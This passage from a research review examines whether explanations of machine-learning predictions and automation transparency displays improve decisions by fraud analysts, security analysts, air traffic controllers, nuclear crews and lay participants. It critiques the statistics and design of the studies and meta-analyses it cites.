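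The analysts caught fewer frauds in all five conditions with explanations than with the score alone, which is more worrying than the researchers' summary suggests. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so gaps of 10 percentage points could be due to chance. The 19-point gap for irrelevant features is harder to attribute to chance. However, the analysts also approved more transactions as the experiment went on, from 72 per cent with the data alone to 86 per cent with the irrelevant features. Since the placebos always came last, the analysts may have caught fewer frauds with them because they had become more lenient.

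The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Accuracy was 0.2 points lower with the three real methods combined than with the score, but with 500 transactions per condition, the data are compatible with a gain or loss of about 4 points. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the transactions as independent although only three people reviewed them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

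The mix of transactions explains part of the disagreement. Half were fraudulent in the 2021 study, compared with the normal 15 per cent or so in the 2022 study. The analysts in the 2021 study still approved roughly three-quarters or more of all transactions, as they might at work, and so missed most of the frauds.

At the normal fraud rate of 15 per cent, the analysts' estimated accuracy with the data alone would have been 77 per cent, because they caught 35.9 per cent of frauds and approved 84.3 per cent of honest purchases (0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3). The same calculation gives 72 per cent with the score and 78 to 80 per cent with explanations. Data alone would no longer be best, although analysts might behave differently if they saw fewer frauds.

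The score would still come last, so the mix of transactions cannot explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Chance might explain the difference, because the first experiment had only 200 transactions in each of these two conditions, and its result was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level (p = 0.08) that both teams used. The task also changed. In 2021 analysts had to approve or decline every transaction, but in 2022 they could escalate the ones they were unsure about.

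Neither team varied the order of the stages. Analysts always saw the score after a round of practice with the data, so practice may account for some of the time the score saved. Practice cannot easily explain why analysts were slower with explanations, because it should have made them faster. Fatigue could explain the slowdown, and so could being in an experiment, since the researchers suspect that some analysts checked more carefully than they would at work. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described reading and double-checking the explanations. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result.

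The analysts also wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the data, and one wanted everything important in a single window to avoid scrolling. The 2022 experiment added the six rows below the existing transaction details on an already full screen. Using the explanation to rearrange or shorten those details might have worked better.

### Showing fewer features

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that idea on security alerts in *ContextBuddy*. Their assistant selects which information about an alert to show. They trained it to imitate the choices of computer programs that simulated analysts. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion-detection system, then classified records of network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack.

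| What people saw | Accuracy | Mean time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only the features the assistant chose | 86.5% | 142 s |
| The assistant's choice, with the option to see the rest | 65.4% | 183 s |

People were significantly faster and more accurate when they saw only the chosen features. They saw SHAP values in every condition, so this result does not show that explanations help. The assistant reduced the amount of material, much as the filtered patient record did in intensive care. The display also gave evidence for and against each class without recommending one, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a prediction.

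Each person classified only four alerts per condition, so the 21-point gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from one type of alert, harmless traffic that the model had mistaken for an attack. Nobody classified this type correctly when the screen showed all the features.

The gain disappeared when people could bring back the other features. Singh and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction needs more expertise. That would matter to professional analysts, who would probably want the option. But this condition always came last and always used the same four alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts could also explain the result.

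### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to reach another answer, such as "the model would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 higher" (an invented example). *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared this style with feature attributions from LIME and if-then rules from Anchors. The study used business-process prediction, in which a model predicts how an ongoing case, here a loan application at a Dutch bank, will end.

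The 179 participants were students, researchers and online workers. Each decided four cases after seeing the model's prediction, then saw an explanation and decided again. The prediction was wrong in two of the four cases. The researchers told some participants that the model was 96 per cent accurate and others that it was 63 per cent accurate, although everyone saw the same model. Those who heard the higher figure made fewer correct decisions even before they saw an explanation.

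Counterfactuals significantly raised the number of correct decisions, by 0.31 out of 4. The increases of about 0.20 with feature attributions and 0.05 with rules were not significant. But the published figures do not show that counterfactuals were better than feature attributions, because a difference of 0.11 between groups of about 60 people could easily arise by chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from having a second chance to think, since no group reconsidered its decisions without an explanation.

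Two averages reported for the main result also add up to more than should be possible. Participants judged four cases, two of them with wrong predictions. Someone who agrees with a wrong prediction cannot also be correct, so each wrong prediction adds at most one to a person's combined count of correct decisions and agreements. Each right prediction adds at most two, which limits the total to six. In the group with the largest gain, the averages after the counterfactual explanation were 2.84 correct decisions and 3.48 agreements, a total of 6.32. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the cases were not as the paper describes them.

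Counterfactuals also did well in a small experiment on security alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Each person used four kinds of display.

| Display | Accuracy | Time | Workload, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
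| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The confidence bar is close to a prediction-only condition, so these are the most favourable results for explanations among the experiments with analysts described here. They need confirmation, because each person saw only four alerts with each display. With so few answers, differences of this size would normally produce an F statistic (the variation between displays relative to the remaining variation) of about 3, but the paper reports 18.4. The paper also does not separate results for right and wrong AI recommendations, so people may just have agreed with the AI more. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the design advice preliminary.

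### Professional analysts and wrong verdicts

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes professionals who look for offences committed by the same person. They welcomed displays of the features behind the AI's ranking and often checked the ranking against their usual method. This checking might protect them from the model's mistakes, but the observations do not show how often it did. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports that the features that appear to matter in an alert about an employee depend on which other employees are chosen for comparison, which gives analysts a reason to be cautious. The study involved no analysts and concludes that any benefit to decisions still needs testing.

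In a larger trial, Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group had no AI help. The second saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email and could open a file with the agent's reasons. The third saw the emails in the agent's order, with those it considered malicious first, but did not know about the agent.

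The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and borrowing reasons from a similar email. The analysts agreed with the agent's verdict, or would have agreed had they seen it, at these rates:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the verdict and reasons | Analysts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
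| Safe, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Safe, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent made little difference when it labelled an email malicious. When it labelled an email safe, analysts were more likely to agree, whether or not it was right. They missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. Whether this reliance is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In a queue of 25 emails, analysts with the agent correctly cleared about four more safe emails and missed 0.3 more malicious ones. Under Bono's payment scheme, catching a malicious email was worth four times as much as clearing a safe one, and by that measure analysts did better with the agent.

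In the paper's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes they never look at emails the agent has cleared, which is how the product works. Most of the gain came from this filtering, and only 17 per cent came from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. Because analysts don't see cleared emails, their over-reliance on "safe" verdicts doesn't affect the figure, but they also can't catch malicious emails the agent wrongly cleared. When analysts did see those emails with the wrong verdict, they still caught about half of them.

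Bono concludes that both the ordering of emails and the explanations made analysts more efficient. The trial cannot support the claim about explanations, because every analyst who saw the agent's verdict could also see its reasons. The agent's ordering may also have contributed to the missed attacks, because analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared email after the five it had flagged, while those working alone could see it anywhere in the queue.

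## Air traffic controllers and supervisors of automated systems

Aircraft keep moving while an air traffic controller reads an explanation, whereas a fraud analyst can leave a transaction open while reading the reasons for its score. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute, so they are 5 nautical miles closer after a controller spends 20 seconds reading. People who supervise drones, ships and power plants face similar time pressure.

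Most experiments on such work test "transparency" displays, which show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. These displays have had better results than explanations of single predictions. People usually judge automated advice more accurately with them and seldom take longer. But most of the participants were not professionals, and the main experiment on trained air traffic controllers did not measure how well they controlled traffic.

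### A heat map for air traffic controllers

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts averaged 15 years' experience as controllers, and most now taught at the school. The students were about to start work at a control centre. In a realistic simulator, both groups saw aircraft on conflicting courses and a computer's proposal for keeping them apart.

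The proposals came from a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a set of candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best ones, and alters and recombines them to make the next set. This one scored routes by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft would fly and how many turns the controller would need to order.

A plain display showed the chosen routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A second display added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had tried, in green where the aircraft stayed more than 7 nautical miles apart and in red where they came closer. If the algorithm proposes a right turn and the controller would have turned the aircraft left, a red area to the left shows the controller that a left turn would bring the aircraft too close together. The length of the green area shows how long the controller can delay a turn.

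The plain display is a prediction-only condition, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heat map. However, the heat map shows the alternatives and is not a feature attribution. A controller could use it to plan a route without considering how the algorithm made its choice.

| Measure | Effect of adding the heat map |
|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) |
| Willingness to use the system | Higher (p = 0.048) |
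| Acceptance, from brain activity | No significant effect (p = 0.070) |
| Belief that the system would improve one's work | No significant effect (p = 0.62) |
| Speed, accuracy and errors | Not measured |

Cartocci and colleagues estimated workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They used two of its rhythms, theta and alpha:

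$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{theta activity at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha activity towards the back}}$$

Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with mental effort, so the theta-to-alpha ratio goes up as people work harder. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in this ratio, mainly because the participants differed so much from one another. With those differences set aside, the figure is about 22 per cent. That effect is respectable, but it comes from one recorded scenario per person with each display. The researchers also tested the heat map's effect on four outcomes, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

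A lower ratio could mean that the heat map made the proposal easier to check, or that people checked it less. Performance data might have shown which explanation was right. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that without such data they can't say whether the lower workload would improve controllers' work, but elsewhere they suggest that these displays could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions.

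Participants, however, thought the plain display allowed faster solutions, and the experts warned that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide critical information. In interviews the experts ended up favouring the plain display, although the questionnaires showed no significant difference between experts and students in how the heat map affected their willingness to use the system. Participants thought the heat map would be more valuable for training and planning than for live control.

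An older experiment did measure how well people kept aircraft apart. Participants acting as controllers accepted or rejected automated advice, and fewer aircraft came into conflict when the advice was more transparent. The experiment is one of 17 covered in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which does not list these participants as experts.

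### Plans, reasons and feature attributions

Eight of the 17 experiments used a scheme from US military research that builds up a display in layers. The table shows an invented example in which an automated assistant helps an operator use several unmanned vehicles to defend a harbour. The last row shows a feature attribution for comparison.

| What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Send the drone to inspect the approaching boat |
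| The reasoning | The drone can arrive in 6 minutes, the patrol vessel in 15 |
| The expected result and its uncertainty | The drone will have fuel for 20 minutes there, or 12 in strong wind |
| A feature attribution | Threat score of 80 for the boat: base value 30, speed +30, course +20 |

The plan is the automation's output, just as a fraud score is a model's output, so only the layers added to the plan can count as an explanation.

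Operators can check the reasoning behind a plan more fully than they can check a feature attribution. They can use a map to check whether the drone is six minutes away. They can also check the boat's speed, but not whether that speed deserves 30 points, because the points describe the model's arithmetic.

Researchers don't agree on what belongs in each layer. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, for instance, describes "high" transparency as an estimate of the automation's confidence, with no mention of expected results. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that designers had put similar information in different layers, sometimes within the same display. They consider the evidence for the military scheme unconvincing, partly because its experiments lack a proper baseline. A good result for "high transparency" in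 one experiment may therefore be weak evidence about a display with the same label in another.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an automated assistant recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

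The assistant was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander intended. Participants performed better as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response times went up. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased both.

Later experiments with similar tasks have mostly confirmed the gain in accuracy. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people agreed or disagreed with advice about managing unmanned vehicles. Greater transparency made them faster and more accurate and lowered their perceived workload. The researchers also warned some participants to slow down and check the display carefully whenever their trust in the automation was inappropriate, but these warnings did not improve accuracy.

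Showing operators how sure the automation is has been less effective. The title of one experiment with novices gives its main result: *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty to a display did not raise trust further. In another test of an interface for unmanned vehicles, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance rose with transparency, but people seemed to find the interface less usable once it showed uncertainty. Designers who removed the uncertainty for that reason would be relying on usability ratings that moved in the opposite direction from performance.

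### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

The strongest evidence from professionals comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues give further details of the results.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
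|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Ran individual components, through controllers and protection systems, for example | Carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant |
| What the transparent displays showed | Automatic activity beside each component, detailed displays of controllers, and messages about what the automation was doing | Separate displays of past and current actions, next steps and alerts |
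| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

In the third experiment, operators also verified plant information less often when they had the transparent displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators did not have enough capacity to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention. For instance, an operator reading a list of completed steps may not see a pressure reading start to drift.

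The position of the displays may not be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments also used some dedicated displays. The operator's job had also changed. When a controller adjusts one valve, the operator can learn something about the plant from its activity. Software that runs an entire start-up is more like a second operator, whose work the human operator must check in addition to doing other tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the transparency principle to this kind of automation.

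It is also unclear how much of the success in the first two experiments came from explanation. The transparent displays showed activity that is largely hidden in a conventional control room, so part of the benefit probably came from seeing the automation's output at all. But in the second experiment, operators rated their understanding of the situation higher when spoken messages gave the cause of a failure as well as the equipment involved than when the messages left out the cause, though such ratings may reflect confidence more than understanding.

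### Whether more information costs time

Van de Merwe and colleagues' review found no consistent benefit from transparency for people who have to accept or reject an automated proposal. Of the four experiments it compares on response time, two found faster responses with more transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, however, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed.

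Fraud analysts, by contrast, took longer when they saw explanations. A likely reason for the difference is that a good transparency display saves the operator some work. In the harbour example, the arrival times saved the operator from having to find each vehicle on the map and estimate its distance. The analysts already had the transaction's details on the screen, so the coloured rows only gave them more to read.

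Wordy displays can still add to workload. Only two of the 17 experiments in the review found higher workload with transparency. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with extra symbols. In the other, people supervised a robot that gave written reasons for its movements. Workload ratings were higher with longer messages that also described what the robot was trying to avoid, apparently because there was more to read, and performance did not improve.

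This evidence does not settle how such displays affect performance when operators have only seconds to respond. An average over many trials can hide a few long delays, and a delay that hardly matters when choosing a search plan could be dangerous when two aircraft are converging. Jalaeian and colleagues advise that operators who have to respond quickly must be able to recognise a pattern on the display even faster, and that highlighting changes from the normal state often helps, but this is design advice rather than a trial result.

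Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, studies a task closer to urgent work. In an experiment with 34 navigators on a system that steers ships away from collisions, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this among the expert studies that generally favour transparency, but also cites van de Merwe's work when warning designers to take care where decisions are urgent.

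One compromise would be to show reasons only when the operator needs them. Fennedy and colleagues, cited by Cartocci and colleagues, concluded that controllers need explanations mainly when they disagree with the automation or have to document a decision. When the advice matches what a controller expected, an explanation may only add to the workload. Cartocci and colleagues' participants also preferred the idea of opening the tools on demand. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators were no more accurate when they could choose the level of transparency than when it was fixed. An on-demand display would still be useful if it saved time without reducing accuracy.

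In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) gave three press operators at a car manufacturer either bare warnings and error codes or warnings with causes, confidence and recommended repairs. Apak recorded response times and accuracy for four faults with each display but reports no figures for either measure. The paper nevertheless concludes that explanations support steadier trust and a more manageable workload. Any benefit might also have come from the recommended repairs, which are advice and don't explain the warning.

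### When the automation is wrong

In three of the four experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review that measured responses to both correct and incorrect proposals, transparency led people to accept more of the correct ones and reject more of the incorrect ones. The fourth found no effect. A greater willingness to agree would not alone explain the improvement, because people would then have accepted more incorrect proposals too. This is stronger evidence that operators can use reasons to tell good advice from bad than anything in the experiments on clinicians or fraud analysts.

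Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that transparency usually helps people accept and reject advice correctly, but that some studies found no benefit, and that in one case people became less accurate because they tended to agree with the automation. Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend on automation more. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots, working as ground operators, judged proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. The pilots checked the proposals less when transparency was higher, which saves time if a proposal is sound but is risky otherwise.

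Depending more on automation can raise people's average accuracy but make them perform worse when the automation fails. Written explanations appeared to have this effect on members of the public judging photographs of moles. The large accuracy gain in the meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish that operators are safer when the automation fails.

Whether displayed reasons help also depends on the kind of mistake. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the assistant made mistakes because it lacked information that the operator had, and displayed reasons are well suited to exposing such a gap. For example, if the commander has ordered the drone to stay over the harbour, an operator who sees only the plan might assume that the assistant has taken the order into account. If the display also shows that the assistant chose the drone for its arrival time alone, the operator has a reason to object.

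Reasons are less helpful when the automation has bad data. If a faulty gauge shows a full tank, the display will list ample fuel as a reason for sending the drone, and the plan will look sound. The operator can catch the error only with another source of information about the fuel.

Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX began with bad data of this sort. Skraaning and colleagues examine them as a failure of transparency. Boeing had added software that lowered the aircraft's nose if a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. In both crashes a faulty sensor set the software off, and the pilots had no display of what it was doing. Their operating manual did not mention the software either. Skraaning and colleagues argue that transparency could have helped the pilots greatly, though they don't recommend it for every automatic function. Electronic stability control in cars, for example,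 works silently and saves many lives. In the 737, a display of the software's activity would at least have shown the pilots what was pushing the nose down, whereas a message that the nose was too high would only have repeated the sensor's error.

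## How far display findings carry over to machine-learning explanations

A designer who has read the display research might argue that well-designed displays help operators combine several pieces of information, and that an explanation of a prediction gives them several pieces to combine, so a well-designed explanation display should help them too.

Transparency displays often helped people judge automated plans, which supports this argument. The argument is much weaker for feature attributions, because the model has already combined the information by the time an attribution appears, and the operator cannot check the result as easily as a gauge reading.

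### What is left for the operator to combine

Displays helped people most when they showed a relationship that mattered for the task. For example, when a process is running normally, the tops of three bars in a graph can form a straight line, which breaks when the process fails. An attribution chart shows how contributions add up to the prediction, a total the operator can already see.

In the invented example that introduced SHAP, a purchase scored 70: a base value of 20, plus 20 for a mismatched address and 30 for a new account. If the purchase is honest and the score is wrong, the contributions still add up to 70, so no drawing of the sum can reveal an error the way a broken line reveals a fault. This is an inference from the definition of SHAP, not an experimental result.

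The operator's task is to combine the prediction with knowledge the model lacks. Suppose the analyst knows this customer has just moved house. The chart usefully shows that the address raised the score, but it does not show what the score should be without that evidence. The analyst might subtract 20 and get 50, but in that example the expected score with only the new account known was 40.

### Checking a reading and checking a reason

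A patient monitor shows a patient's state, while an attribution describes how a model used the patient's data. An anaesthetist who doubts a blood pressure reading can measure it again, but a fraud analyst cannot check the points an attribution assigns to each input, and neither can the operator who sees the boat's threat score.

Some explanations point to something the operator can check. In visual inspection, for example, an explanation can mark a spot on a product for the inspector to check for a defect. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged 200 product images with a model's help. Those who saw explained predictions performed better than those who saw unexplained ones, and they were no slower (about 4.5 and 4.6 seconds per image).

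To improve performance, an explanation also has to contain something the person did not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people tried to recognise deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation made them more accurate. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference. The reanalysis found that the explanations in the second experiment contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own answers already reflected. Highlighting the word "terrible" in a bad review, for instance, would add little to what a reader already knows.

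### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. For yes-or-no decisions,

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

where a is the share of predictions that are right, r is the share of right predictions that people follow, and w is the share of wrong predictions that they follow. In an invented example, a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and people follow 80 per cent of its right predictions and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. They are correct in 68 per cent of cases. If a persuasive display raises both rates by 10 points, accuracy rises to 72 per cent, although people now miss more of the model's mistakes.

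Three online experiments measured how often people followed right and wrong predictions. The earliest, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (AAAI 2021), had 300 participants read descriptions of real people. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether a person had a high income. They worked alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an if-then rule from the explanation method Anchors.

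Predictions made people more accurate at judging incomes, where the model was right 84 per cent of the time, but made no significant difference for reoffending, where it was right 69 per cent of the time. Adding the rules did not significantly change accuracy in either task. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly improve this. Ten of the 100 people with predictions alone were more accurate than the model, compared with four of the 100 who also had rules.

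The experiment could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about 5 percentage points, although the researchers say that a lack of statistical power does not explain the result. They planned the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect. Scores in one of the groups had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and with that much variation, a comparison between two groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

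Three of the same researchers later tested written explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 320 people predicted incomes or whether school students would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o made its own predictions and justified them to three groups in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A fourth group saw only the predictions.

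Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive reasons. The true delay was probably longer than measured, because the text appeared word by word and the researchers started timing only when it was complete.

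### When people changed their minds

Spillner and colleagues could examine more closely how explanations affect decisions, because their participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. They analysed data from 283 people, who each judged 15 university students. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw a feature attribution in one of three forms: coloured highlights on the table of student data, a separate bar chart, or a written description.

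When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, participants switched in 43 per cent of cases. They switched more often when the AI was right (48 per cent) than when it was wrong (34 per cent), so they had some ability to judge its advice. Bar charts and text made participants significantly more likely to switch than no explanation did, while highlights had no significant effect.

The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation. The paper presents these odds ratios as how many times as likely people were to switch, but the probability of switching only roughly doubled. At the statistical model's reference values, it was about 36 per cent without an explanation, 74 per cent with a bar chart and 79 per cent with text. The estimates are also very imprecise, and the interval for the bar-chart odds ratio runs from 1.2 to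 20.7.

Switching more often is useful only if people switch for the right suggestions. Spillner and colleagues report these rates for some of the groups:

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

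People without AI experience who read the text switched to wrong suggestions almost as readily as to right ones. People with experience judged the text more carefully, but with bar charts they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, so they are only tentative evidence that a clear explanation can lead people to follow wrong suggestions.

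Another weakness in the comparison between formats is that the researchers ran the experiment in two rounds and produced the AI's suggestions and reasons differently in each. In the first round, which included the highlights and the group without explanations, they wrote the suggestions themselves and worked out reasons to fit. In the second, which included the bar charts and text, a real model made the predictions and SHAP generated the reasons. Both systems were right 73 per cent of the time, but they may have made different mistakes or given reasons that were not equally convincing.

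Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so participants had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. If operators do the same, explanations will rarely help them catch a mistake they share with the model.

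### Applying the layout and colour rules

When a chart sorts inputs by the size of their contributions, an input's position can change from one prediction to the next, so an analyst who wants to know whether account age mattered has to search for it each time. With a fixed order, a practised analyst would know where to look, and the largest contribution would still stand out because its bar is the longest.

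The recommendation to keep inputs in a fixed order is an inference from research on menus and control rooms. A sorted chart may be better for someone who wants only the main reason. A fixed order is impractical for a model with thousands of inputs unless the designer groups them. People need practice to benefit from fixed positions, so a test with a few cases could favour sorting even if a fixed order would help people who use the chart every day.

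Of the experiments described here, Spillner and colleagues' study comes closest to testing layout. The highlights and the bar chart conveyed the same kind of information in the same colours, but the highlights were on a table that participants had already read. People took 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with the highlights as with no explanation, and 3.2 times as long with the bar chart. The researchers point out that people already knew the table but had to find the relevant inputs on the chart.

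That result fits the case for keeping information in a familiar place, but the chart also gave people more to read, and the two formats came from different rounds of the study. The researchers also did not compare a sorted chart with an unsorted one. People may have been quicker with the highlights partly because they paid less attention to them, since the highlights did not significantly change how often people switched.

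Colour raises a similar problem. In SHAP's usual charts, red means that an input raised the prediction, but an operator may read it as "bad". For example, a chart for a model that predicts survival would show a healthy pulse in red because it raised the prediction. If that chart sat beside a patient monitor that uses red for alarms, a hurried clinician might take the pulse for a problem, or become slower to react to red on the monitor.

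Both dangers are inferences from other displays, such as the plant diagrams on which nuclear operators missed fewer alarms when ordinary valves were grey. In a simple direct test, researchers could show two groups the same predictions and charts, with the colours reversed for one group, and compare their decisions and their answers about which inputs raised the prediction.

Until someone runs such a test, a designer could reserve red for alarms and show the direction of each contribution by placing its bar on one side of the zero line or the other. This follows established practice for other displays and takes little effort, though it may not improve decisions.

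### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, including some that are too small to be conclusive individually. Because experiments use different measures, researchers usually convert each result to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The fraction is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of about 2 points.

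*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The anaesthesia and ultrasound experiments showed the same pattern.

The researchers also compared results from systems with and without explanations:

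| Comparison | With explanation (142 results) | Without explanation (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Neither difference is significant. In the first row, explanations appear to make almost no difference. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.20 to 0.14, which is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. But the two columns contain different mixtures of experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could fail to show a real benefit.

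Meta-analyses that compare explained predictions with unexplained ones answer the question more directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) examined studies of AI with and without explanations. According to Marusich and colleagues, it showed that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve performance over predictions alone.

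Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with explained predictions than with no support, but Haag concluded that the explanations were not the decisive cause. A later journal article, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), describes the gain from adding explanations to predictions as small. It also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

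One recent result appears to favour explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI programs to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Compared with working alone, people gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the analysis compares different experiments and its baseline is people working alone, not people given an unexplained answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. They also found larger gains when the AI was better than people at the task. If explanations made people more willing to follow a stronger AI, the gain could have come from persuasion. Explanations from generative AI may also contain facts or arguments that help with the task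 directly, unlike the bars of an attribution chart.

Together, these analyses make a large average benefit unlikely for the kinds of explanation researchers have tested most. They provide much less evidence about the best explanation for a particular job, because the effects vary widely and many of the participants were not operators.

### Were the explanations badly designed?

Supporters of the transfer argument can reply that many experiments tested poor explanations or used explanations for unsuitable tasks. Early display researchers made a similar mistake when they compared polygons with weak bar graphs.

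Poor presentation may be why some machine-learning explanations did not help. The AAAI experiment used Anchors rules, which people understood least well of the six displays Kaufman and colleagues compared. The explanations shown to fraud analysts added six rows to an already crowded screen. Explanations did help people recognise deceptive texts and inspect products, and Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations also improved decisions. The AAAI researchers suggested that explanations may be useful only when the material is highly intuitive, such as photographs of food.

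People may also need to learn which reasons to distrust, which they can do only if they find out when the model was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Feedback is not enough, though, because the AAAI participants received it after every decision and the rules still did not significantly help them.

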